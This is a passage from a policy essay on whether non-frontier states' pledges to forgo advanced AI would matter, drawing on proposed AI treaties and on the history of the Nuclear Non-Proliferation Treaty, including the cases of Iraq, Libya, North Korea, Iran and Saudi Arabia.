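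Members would accept checks on their own AI development like those in MIRI's draft. They would also restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of outsiders' AI services. If a country went ahead with dangerous research, they would impose penalties agreed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Members would act at the same time so that none would face retaliation alone. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying outside, until each superpower had to worry that the other would join first.

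The obligations would begin only when the members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The 20 countries behind the September call have about 6 per cent of the world's people, so they would need India or several other very populous countries to join.

Before that point, signing would risk almost nothing, so it would be weak evidence that a government feared superintelligence. Afterwards, members would have to risk their trade with the two largest economies, making this one of the most demanding promises in the field. A government that did not fear superintelligence would have little reason to take that risk, so staying in the coalition would be credible evidence that a government does fear it.

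The proposal's obvious weakness is that the United States could press members one by one. A coalition may promise to share the costs of retaliation, but the United States could still offer one country an exemption and threaten another with tariffs until both wanted to leave. The proposal's defenders concede that its first version does not address this. They suggest very heavy penalties for defectors, but they rely mainly on members believing that even the best outcome of superintelligence would be an all-powerful United States that left their own states with no real independence. They argue that a government that believed this would be hard to tempt.

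Few governments have shown that kind of conviction, and heavy penalties might deter states from joining. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, shows how such pressure affects Europe. Europe plans to buy large volumes of American AI chips and invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States, which gives Washington leverage. But the EU has stayed out of Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, and CERRE finds that excessive unilateral pressure makes Europeans want to depend less on American suppliers. Pressing allies one by one could therefore weaken a coalition this year, though it could also strengthen the case for one later.

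### Leaving the agreement

A promise about the distant future is worth little if the state can easily withdraw before then. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO that would cap the computing power used in training. Finke recommends letting members leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

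Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a state outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, the members would want to be free of the limit before that state could overtake them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier facility in around four, so Finke chooses four months. This is fairly short compared with other treaties. The original Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required six months' notice, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

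Finke would recommend having no withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. This gives the leading states another reason to want future entrants in the treaty, because each capable state that joined would weaken the case for letting the United States or China leave at short notice.

However, if a future entrant can withdraw on four months' notice, its promise loses most of its value. Suppose Kazakhstan joined in 2027 and had the money, engineers and chips for a frontier model by 2037. It could give notice while building its data centre and leave the treaty before construction finished. The promise would have bound Kazakhstan only for the ten years in which it could not have built such a model anyway. Requiring extraordinary circumstances for withdrawal might not help much, since most such clauses let the departing state decide whether those circumstances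 exist.

Finke would end the agreement after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A non-frontier state would give up almost nothing by promising not to build a frontier model for that long, because it could hardly build one alone in that time.

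Leaving MIRI's agreement would be much harder. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable every cluster above the limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later pursued superintelligence, it would still face sanctions, sabotage or attack. The more chips a state had acquired, the more it would lose by leaving. Kazakhstan would lose little if it left in 2027 but a great deal if it left in 2037, when its promise would start to matter.

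That works only if someone enforces the surrender. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop it. A government planning to leave an AI agreement would also have good reason to hide some of its chips before giving notice.

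## Nuclear treaty members with no weapons ambitions: did the promise matter?

The NPT provides the longest record of states promising not to build a weapon that most of them could not have built. It has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares that forecast with the nine countries that have them today. Dozens of other countries have the money and the scientists to build a bomb. It is much less clear how much of their restraint the treaty caused, or what the promises of countries like Kenya added.

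### What members promised, and when they joined

The treaty lets five states keep their nuclear weapons for now: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. They agree to pursue disarmament. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them. It also accepts safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A member can leave on three months' notice, a month less than Finke proposes for an AI agreement, if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

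The less nuclear industry a member has, the less it gives up by accepting safeguards. A state with very little can sign a Small Quantities Protocol, which removes most of its duty to declare material and most of the inspectors' access, as Kaplow explains in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*. Members are supposed to have a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but the average delay has been nearly ten years. In 1995, only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement.

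*The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes joining the NPT as a costly signal, because a member accepts limits on its conduct and stakes its reputation. The description is fair for Japan, which had reactors for inspectors to visit. It is hard to apply to a country with no reactors, which gave up almost nothing by joining.

Countries with no nuclear weapons ambitions, and no weapons programme to give up, joined the treaty early. Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began the process at the United Nations in 1958, and Finland was the first to sign the finished treaty, according to Lottaz and Iwama's *Neutral Europe and the Creation of the Nonproliferation Regime*. Iceland and New Zealand ratified it in 1969, and Kenya and Uruguay in 1970.

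Many states with a real choice about building nuclear weapons took longer to join. Italy and West Germany ratified in 1975, Japan in 1976, Switzerland in 1977 and Spain in 1987. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling the bombs it had built. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, and both had previously shown interest in nuclear weapons.

The division has exceptions. In 1957, American intelligence named Canada and Sweden among ten leading candidates for the bomb, and both had ratified the treaty by January 1970. But the general pattern holds statistically. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, describes Way and Sasikumar's analysis of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States joined relatively quickly if they were in safe surroundings or would have found a bomb technically or economically difficult to build. Those with more to lose by giving up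 the option tended to lag, which is consistent with a selection effect.

### Why a low rate of weapons programmes proves little

Suppose 95 of a treaty's 100 members never wanted nuclear weapons, and the other five all start secret programmes to build them. Then 95 per cent of the members have kept their promise, even though the treaty failed in every case where it could have changed what a member did.

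Now suppose that 20 states stayed outside and ten of them are pursuing nuclear weapons. A researcher comparing the two groups would find programmes in 5 per cent of members and 50 per cent of outsiders. The tenfold gap comes entirely from who joined. If 50 more uninterested states join, the rate among members drops to 3.3 per cent and the treaty looks even more effective, though it still has not stopped anyone.

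If the treaty had instead persuaded four of the five to give up, the rate among the original 100 members would have been 1 per cent rather than 5. The overall rate would change little, even though the treaty had worked in four cases out of five. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to know which five states wanted the bomb, and those states have the most reason to hide it.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whom Potter quotes, thinks the NPT looks successful mainly because "few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He adds that if the treaty had been holding back many states, we would expect many more of them to have built bombs before it was widely in force, and few did. The argument is reasonable, but a bomb was harder to build in 1960 than in 1990, so the earlier years are an imperfect guide to what would have happened later without a treaty.

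*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of an essay from the think tank CSIS, describes three kinds of government that might join the treaty. The first never wanted nuclear weapons. The second was planning to get them, joined reluctantly because of pressure or the offer of nuclear technology, and then found that inspections stood in its way. The third joins with no such plans, but its successor wants the bomb and regrets the commitment. The successor could withdraw, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its intentions to every hostile government.

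This last case matters most for states that give up nothing when they sign. It shows how an empty promise could begin to constrain a state twenty years later, under a government that did not make it. But all three kinds of government have the same reason to say they never wanted a bomb, so the membership list does not show which is which.

### Whether a treaty can select and constrain at once

In 2005, political scientists argued about how to separate the two effects, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's agreement as a test case. Countries that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for current transactions such as imports. Beth Simmons had estimated in 2000 that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

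Jana von Stein challenged this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). Countries tended to change their behaviour about four years before they signed, which suggests that something other than signing influenced them. For example, a government determined to open its economy might both sign and comply, but researchers cannot observe that determination directly. When von Stein used a statistical model intended to correct for such hidden causes, the estimated effect fell to 13 points, and von Stein concluded that the commitment did little to constrain countries.

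Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most governments sign a treaty only if they mean to comply, but that the treaty can still constrain them if circumstances change and they are tempted to cheat. A government that has staked its reputation on a treaty will try harder to resist that temptation than a similar government that never signed. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that good behaviour before signing may itself be an effect of the treaty, since a government that plans to sign has reason to make sure it can comply.

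They then disputed the numbers, arguing that most of the fall from 27 points to 13 came from other modeling choices, such as how to handle the passage of time. When they switched off the correction for hidden causes in von Stein's own model, the main estimate rose only from about 13 points to 16.

Their alternative was matching, which compares each country that signed with a similar country that did not. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 new signatories. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points. This is quite strong evidence that signing had some effect, though the size of that effect remains uncertain. Matching accounts only for traits that researchers can measure, so a hidden difference in political will could still explain part of the result.

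Simmons and Hopkins seem to be right on the main point, that evidence of willing states joining a treaty does not show the treaty is useless. But their argument applies only when a member is tempted to break the treaty. Finance ministers face that temptation in most currency crises, while many NPT members have never been tempted to build nuclear weapons, so the treaty has had nothing to constrain in their case.

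### Estimates of the NPT's own effect

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used matching to study the NPT's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), with data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, as a stand-in for how willing it already was to do without nuclear weapons, then paired members with non-members that had similar estimates. According to CSIS, they found that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

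The method depends on how well the estimate captures what governments privately wanted. If governments with a secret interest in the bomb stayed out of the treaty for reasons missing from the model, some of the treaty's apparent effect would come from which governments chose to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how serious this problem could be and found that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still shrink it.

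Fuhrmann and Lupu also surveyed 13 quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Those seven are weaker evidence against the treaty than they seem, because so few countries have ever built a bomb that a study could easily miss a real effect, and reclassifying one or two secret programmes can change the result. But the six favourable results could also have arisen solely because states that didn't want nuclear weapons were more likely to join.

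Potter describes a result that is more informative about how the treaty might work. Philipp Bleek found that signing the NPT made no difference to whether a state started a weapons programme, but that members that started one were less likely to finish it. If the promise itself restrained states, we would expect fewer members to start one. Inspections and foreign pressure are a more natural explanation for programmes that stop halfway, although Bleek's study has the same selection problem as the others.

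According to CSIS, it may be impossible to settle with statistics whether the promise mattered. The ideal experiment would rerun history without the treaty. The next best would assign membership at random, as a drug trial assigns patients, but governments choose whether to join. Economists call this a "fundamentally unidentified question", one that the available data could not answer even if they were accurate and plentiful.

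That is a good reason not to treat 6.65 and 1.14 per cent as established facts, but a weaker reason to doubt that the treaty had some effect. CSIS itself calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, and a sceptic should probably give it some weight.

Another limit of the study matters more for states like Kenya. The study compares members with non-members, so it can detect only how membership affected the member itself. If Kenya's signature made other governments a little less interested in the bomb, including some outside the treaty, weapons programmes would become rarer in both groups, and the gap between them might not change.

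### Whether wide membership reassured capable states

In the *Membership* chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) explains how such an influence could work. A state that could build nuclear weapons will be reluctant to give them up unless it expects other states to do the same. It cannot know their intentions, so it looks for signs that the system is effective: how many states have joined, how strong the inspections are, whether violators are punished, and whether members have a history of cooperating. As these signs improve, more states join.

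In this theory, members with no weapons ambitions still matter. Kenya gives up nothing by signing, but it raises the number of members, and a hesitant government in Japan or Switzerland may take wide membership as evidence that the treaty will last. Scholars of international organisations usually expect that a treaty can demand a lot or attract many members, but not both. Kaplow argues that wide membership helped make the NPT look strong.

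The evidence comes from archives and from statistical tests on membership. A related article, which Kaplow summarises in *Research*, covers weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010. Members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when there had been more violations in recent years. This is consistent with each state complying only if others do. It could also have other causes, such as growing tension in one region driving several neighbours towards the bomb at about the same time.

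Even if Kaplow is right about violations, promises from states without weapons ambitions may not be reassuring. A violation by Iraq is alarming because Iraq might have succeeded in building a weapon. An anxious government learns very little from Iceland's continued compliance, since Iceland was going to comply anyway. An Italian defence minister in 1974 surely gave more weight to West Germany's promise than to Iceland's, though a count of members treats them equally.

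Membership totals are also hard to interpret because they almost always rose. Inspections became stronger over the same decades and the Cold War ended, so states may have joined because others had, or because of something else that changed in that period.

### Australia and Switzerland

Kaplow illustrates the theory with Australia and Switzerland. They are good tests because both had considered nuclear weapons and signed the treaty years before ratifying it.

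The Swiss government declared in 1958 that its army should have nuclear weapons, and voters rejected a constitutional ban on them in 1962. When Switzerland signed the NPT in November 1969, the government said it would not put the treaty to parliament until it had sufficiently universal support. In saying so, the government came close to stating Kaplow's theory, which is meant to explain the behavior of governments like this one.

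It is less clear whose support the Swiss were waiting for. More than 40 states had ratified by March 1970, most of them with no interest in nuclear weapons, but Switzerland waited until March 1977. By then Italy and West Germany, its two large neighbours without the bomb, had ratified, and so had Japan. The timing suggests that the early ratifications were not enough for Switzerland, and that it was waiting for promises from industrial states that could have built a bomb themselves. Switzerland also depended on imported fuel for its nuclear power stations, and suppliers had become much stricter by then. Even after ratifying, it kept a small committee on nuclear weapons until 1988.

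Australia fits the theory less well. John Gorton's government signed the treaty in February 1970 but stressed that signing was not a decision to ratify. It was also planning a reactor at Jervis Bay that could have produced plutonium for weapons, though the next prime minister shelved the project. Labor won the December 1972 election, and Gough Whitlam's new government ratified the treaty the following month.

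China, India, Indonesia and Japan were all still outside the treaty at that point, so if Australia had been waiting for reassurance about Asia, it had received little. The change of government explains the date better. A forecasting project that Potter directed also found the treaty less central to Australia's nuclear policy than people often assume, although the Australian elite regarded membership as part of being a country in good standing. That attitude leaves some role for the small members, because staying out harms a country's standing only when most others have joined.

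### Pressure from suppliers and allies

Reassurance is one of many explanations for why states join nuclear treaties. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups them under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that depend on membership, and domestic politics. International pressure is the most serious alternative to Kaplow's account, and India's nuclear test of May 1974 is an unusually good case for comparing the two.

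India's 1974 nuclear test did not break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because India was not a member, but it made the whole non-proliferation effort look weak. American officials wondered whether the NPT was dead. Yet South Korea and Italy ratified the treaty in 1975, and Japan did in 1976. If states join when the system looks effective, the test should have made hesitant states more hesitant.

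*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses newly available documents to explain why. In 1969, Richard Nixon had ordered his government not to press other countries to ratify. Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to join, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions. The Indian test led Washington to reverse this policy. American officials led Italy and Japan to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification, and Kissinger withdrew his earlier advice. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on joining.

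Kaplow's mechanism also operated in these countries, but in the opposite direction. Opponents of the treaty in Italy and Japan argued that the Indian test showed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were failing, so their countries should delay or keep their options open. The threat to nuclear supplies outweighed these doubts.

Kaplow objects that American pressure does not easily explain why membership rose when it did. O'Mahoney's history weakens that objection but does not remove it, because it shows that the pressure changed sharply in 1974. CSIS points out that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War, when the two superpowers no longer had blocs of allies to discipline. Pressure is probably a better explanation than reassurance for why Italy and South Korea joined, but reassurance may be the better explanation for some of the later members.

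A further difficulty for both accounts is that states often decided against the bomb before they joined the treaty. Etel Solingen, whose study of nine states Potter discusses, found that most of their decisions to remain non-nuclear came before ratification, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Solingen attributes these decisions largely to governments that wanted foreign trade and investment. On this view, reassurance and pressure explain when these states signed but not why they had no bomb, though signing could still have constrained a later government.

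Canada, a non-nuclear member, demonstrably influenced other states. Its own promise helped, because it could hardly have demanded that South Korea join a treaty that Canada had refused to join. But South Korea also wanted Canadian reactors, and Kenya had nothing comparable to offer alongside its promise. In AI, the Netherlands is in a position more like Canada's than Kenya's because it is home to ASML.

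### What the early joiners contributed

States with no weapons ambitions made one easily documented contribution, which was to help the treaty take effect sooner. It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and countries such as Ireland, Iceland and Botswana supplied most of the 40. If these countries had waited for Japan and West Germany, the treaty would have begun years later, and Canada could not have demanded in 1974 that other states join a treaty already in force.

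Some scholars credit treaty members with no weapons ambitions with changing what governments regard as normal. In 1961, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute the decline partly to a new norm, under which countries that became independent after the resolution saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good global citizen.

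The share of states with nuclear weapons activities would have fallen even without a norm against them. Dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and hardly any could have afforded a weapons programme, so the number of states grew much faster than the number that might want a bomb. This is the same problem as in the example of 100 members. The norm may still have been real, though. Müller and Schmidt also note that older states began to end their nuclear weapons activities in this period, which the arrival of new states cannot explain.

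Wide membership also makes refusing to join much more revealing. Peh and Park argue that staying out of the NPT can expose a state's wish to keep nuclear weapons, as it did with India. In 1970, most states were outside the treaty, including many that were merely slow to join. Today the only states outside it are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which all have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, which has existed only since 2011.

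## States that joined the nuclear treaty early and sought weapons later

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and Libya in 1975, when neither could have built a nuclear weapon, and both later tried to get one. They are the closest nuclear parallel to a state that renounces frontier AI in 2027 and wants it in 2040. North Korea, which joined in 1985, is a looser parallel because it was already building the reactor that would produce the plutonium for its first bombs.

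All three states broke their pledges. Their cases can show how long a breach stays hidden, what exposes it and what slows it. We cannot use them to estimate how often early pledges hold, since a government that dropped the idea of a bomb because of its pledge would leave few traces.

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment raises the share of one rare uranium isotope from under 1 per cent to about 90. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state has to separate it chemically by reprocessing the fuel. The NPT forbids neither enrichment nor reprocessing, so a member that declares all its nuclear material can legally come quite close to building a bomb.

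### Iraq

When Iraq joined the treaty, its main nuclear asset was a small Soviet research reactor. Iraq's safeguards agreement took effect on 29 February 1972, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iraq and the Agency* (1973).

Accounts differ on when Iraq began to seek a bomb. The *Iraq Nuclear Overview* from NTI, an American nuclear-security non-profit, dates the weapons programme to the early 1970s. It quotes Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, describing the purchase of a French reactor in 1975 as "the first Arab attempt at nuclear arming". But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until Israel bombed that reactor in June 1981. Both may be partly right, since a leader can want a bomb for years without starting a programme to build it. On Braut-Hegghammer's account, Iraq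 kept its treaty pledge for about twelve years, until the air strike prompted it to seek a weapon.

After the strike, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses enormous magnets. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and then abandoned it. In 1987, Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant at Tarmiya that could make 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year.

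IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. At the Tuwaitha research centre they saw only the declared buildings, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. The press had speculated about secret work there, but the agency had no hard information. Iraq even made three grams of plutonium in a safeguarded facility without declaring it, as the French delegate complained in the board debate recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Iraq even celebrated having ratified the treaty: at its request, the agency circulated a *Statement By the Iraqi Ministry of Foreign Affairs on the Twentieth Anniversary* in January 1990.

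Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was exposed only after its defeat in Kuwait. In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use for nuclear weapons and sent in the IAEA to check. Iraq at first denied having any such material. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the first inspection team noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the team had left.

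Thorne, who led a later mission, describes how the second team went looking for the discs. Guards refused to let the team into a military camp, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment, including the discs, which were magnets. On 7 July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. On 18 July, the IAEA's board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement, the first such finding under the NPT.

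The pledge did make the hidden uranium illegal, and the Security Council relied on the IAEA board's finding when it ruled that Iraq had violated the NPT. Because of the pledge, the IAEA also kept accounts of the enriched fuel in Iraq's declared reactors. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Saddam ordered a crash programme to turn that fuel into a weapon. The IAEA later judged that the programme could have yielded enough uranium for one crude bomb by the end of 1991. Inspectors, who came every six months, would probably have noticed before then that fuel was missing or that Iraq was keeping them out, but they could only have reported it.

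Inspections probably also helped push Iraq's weapons work into hidden sites and slower methods, but it is hard to say how much because the Israeli strike on the Osiraq reactor pushed it in the same direction. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the strike forced Iraq onto a harder technical route but also started the weapons programme, which had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb a decade later. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that the strike caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

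Iraq's disarmament resulted mainly from its military defeat. Canada's delegate told the IAEA board that the world had been able to deal with Iraq's breach essentially because Iraq was the aggressor in the Gulf war, and that this might not be the case next time. Inspectors later destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings, according to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of the agency's reports. Even with the power to do this, they learned a good deal about the centrifuge programme and the bomb design only after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country in 1995.

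### Libya

Libya had money and uranium but little industry. When its safeguards agreement took effect in July 1980, its declared programme consisted of a Soviet research reactor and a small test assembly. It had also bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger. Libya later confirmed that its programme had aimed at nuclear weapons from the mid-1980s until 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

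In January 1984, Libyan officials met A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran a black market in nuclear technology. Khan offered to sell them centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The senior Libyan official thought the technology was too demanding for the country and turned the offer down. Libya bought some centrifuge designs from Khan around 1990 and felt it had overpaid.

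Libya tried again in 1995 and had a single centrifuge working by October 2000. It then ordered 10,000 of a better model. Parts began to arrive in bulk in December 2002, but none of the rotating parts came. Khan's network also supplied documents on how to design and build a bomb, but the IAEA concluded that Libya could not make the components.

After about two decades, Libya had no enriched uranium and no weapon. Weak industry and dependence on foreign suppliers held it back much more than inspections did. The inspectors missed its secret imports and the experiments in which it used its declared reactor to make a tiny amount of plutonium. The treaty may have helped indirectly, because export controls, which rest partly on it, made centrifuges hard to buy openly. Libya got the parts through firms and individuals in 13 countries, a long supply chain that could fail at many points.

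On 19 December 2003, Libya itself revealed its nuclear weapons programme and announced that it would give it up, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. It briefed the head of the IAEA the next day. Historians still argue over how far Libya acted because of sanctions, the seizure or the invasion of Iraq that spring, but no inspection forced it to act.

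The pledge became more useful when Libya disarmed, because Libya could return to an existing agreement, with inspectors ready to verify its compliance, instead of negotiating new terms. On 10 March 2004, the IAEA's board found that Libya had breached its agreement, but it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only" (Annan, 2004, *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*). Iraq and Libya had both hidden uranium and enrichment work for years, so the response to a breach evidently depends on much more than the breach itself.

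### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, the Soviet Union had reportedly made joining a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea had been building its own reactor at Yongbyon since 1979. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the country started that reactor in 1986 and began work on a reprocessing plant around 1987.

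North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years after the deadline, and other governments could do little except complain. For most of that time, the country had the standing of a treaty member while inspectors could not see its most important plants.

North Korea provides the best evidence in any of these cases that safeguards can catch a state determined to cheat. Inspectors found the deception quickly once they had access. North Korea had declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, all from a single reprocessing operation in 1990. Laboratory analysis showed that several operations had taken place, and the waste did not match the plutonium. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised buildings that appeared to be waste stores. In February 1993, nine months after the first declaration, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of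 both.

The North Korean case is much less encouraging about enforcement. North Korea refused the inspection and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty. The board found it in breach on 1 April, and the Security Council then voted to "invite" it to comply. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer work out how much plutonium the reactor had made.

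In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme in return for fuel oil and two modern reactors worth about $4 billion. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to verify the freeze, which stopped work on a larger reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. The promised reward and the risk of war probably explain the freeze better than the original treaty pledge does, although inspections under that pledge had brought the dispute into the open. Fischer reports that American critics objected to paying North Korea to stop something it should not have been doing.

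The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and declared itself out of the treaty from 11 January 2003. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

North Korea left the nuclear treaty on one day's notice, arguing that the notice it gave in 1993 still counted and that only one of the required 90 or so days remained. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject a departing member's reasons. The IAEA points out that neither the members nor the Security Council ever issued an agreed statement on North Korea's status. The legal right to inspect a member ends when it leaves, and the treaty does not require it to hand back what it built or imported. In 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations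 it committed before leaving. MIRI's draft AI treaty would go further by requiring a departing member to give up its large computing clusters first.

### Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA (1974). The shah's government accepted it, and the Islamic Republic inherited it after the 1979 revolution. In 2002, an exile group exposed a secret enrichment plant. The Security Council then ordered Iran to stop enriching. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran did not comply with most of the Council's requirements. A 2015 deal limited the programme until the United States abandoned the deal in 2018.

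Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes. By then, the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran told the agency that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed a "firm commitment" to resume safeguards when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

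Iran was still a member of the treaty in mid-November. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, described growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader.

Shortly before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The estimate was precise because Iran was still letting inspectors count the material. The strikes destroyed equipment, but the agency also lost much of what it knew as a result, and nobody outside Iran can now verify where all of the uranium is. MIRI's draft treaty could lead to the same problem, because it would allow members to attack a prohibited AI project and would then need inspectors to find out what had survived.

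### Rules for states with almost nothing to inspect

Since the early 1970s, the IAEA has offered the Small Quantities Protocol, which waives most reporting and inspections, to spare itself and small states pointless work. The original version was open to any state with no nuclear material in a reactor or similar facility and only small amounts elsewhere, for example less than ten tonnes of natural uranium. If such a state built a reactor, it did not have to give the agency the design until six months before nuclear material arrived.

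The protocol made sense for Iceland, but it relied on a state's word that it had almost no nuclear material, and inspectors had little right to check. Its limit of ten tonnes of natural uranium is also the amount from which the IAEA thinks a state with an enrichment plant might be able to make a bomb. In 2005, the agency's board tightened the terms. A state planning a nuclear facility could no longer have a protocol, and holders of the new version had to submit an inventory and allow inspections. States that already had the old version kept it until they agreed to change.

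Saudi Arabia negotiated the old version of the small quantities protocol just before the IAEA changed it. It then began building a small research reactor in Riyadh with Argentine help, and by 2019 satellite images showed the building nearly finished. The reactor is much too small to make useful amounts of plutonium, and Saudi Arabia had broken no rule. But its crown prince had said in 2018 that the country would get a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did, and it had large plans for nuclear power and uranium mining. The IAEA urged it for years to give up the protocol. Saudi Arabia asked to do so in July 2024, and the protocol ended on 31 December.

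Saudi Arabia's exemption outlasted the reason for it because ending it required Saudi consent. An AI treaty would have equally good reasons to exempt states without the relevant chips, such as Moldova, from quarterly chip reports. To avoid the same problem, the exemption could end automatically when a state orders a large number of chips or approves a large data centre, well before anyone switches the chips on.

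### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many stress differences between the two: AI is software, private companies lead its development, and governments do not share a fear of it like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is a fair defence, though some of the works warn that nuclear history is a single case.

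Building a large AI data centre is at least as conspicuous as building Iraq's plant at Tarmiya, which was revealed partly by its electricity supply. A gigawatt site needs far more power, and few suppliers can provide its chips. Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, argues that checks on AI could be about as manageable as nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on chips and developed the methods in time. Libya's experience supports this focus on hardware, since thousands of centrifuge parts were useless without rotors. Advanced AI chips are even harder to make or replace.

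But inspectors would struggle to learn what the chips had done. In North Korea, plutonium and its waste preserved a chemical record that contradicted the government's account. A chip that has just trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has spent the month running a translation service. Inspectors would need tamper-proof logs or monitoring devices in place before the training began. Better algorithms could also shrink a forbidden run until it no longer needs a conspicuous site.

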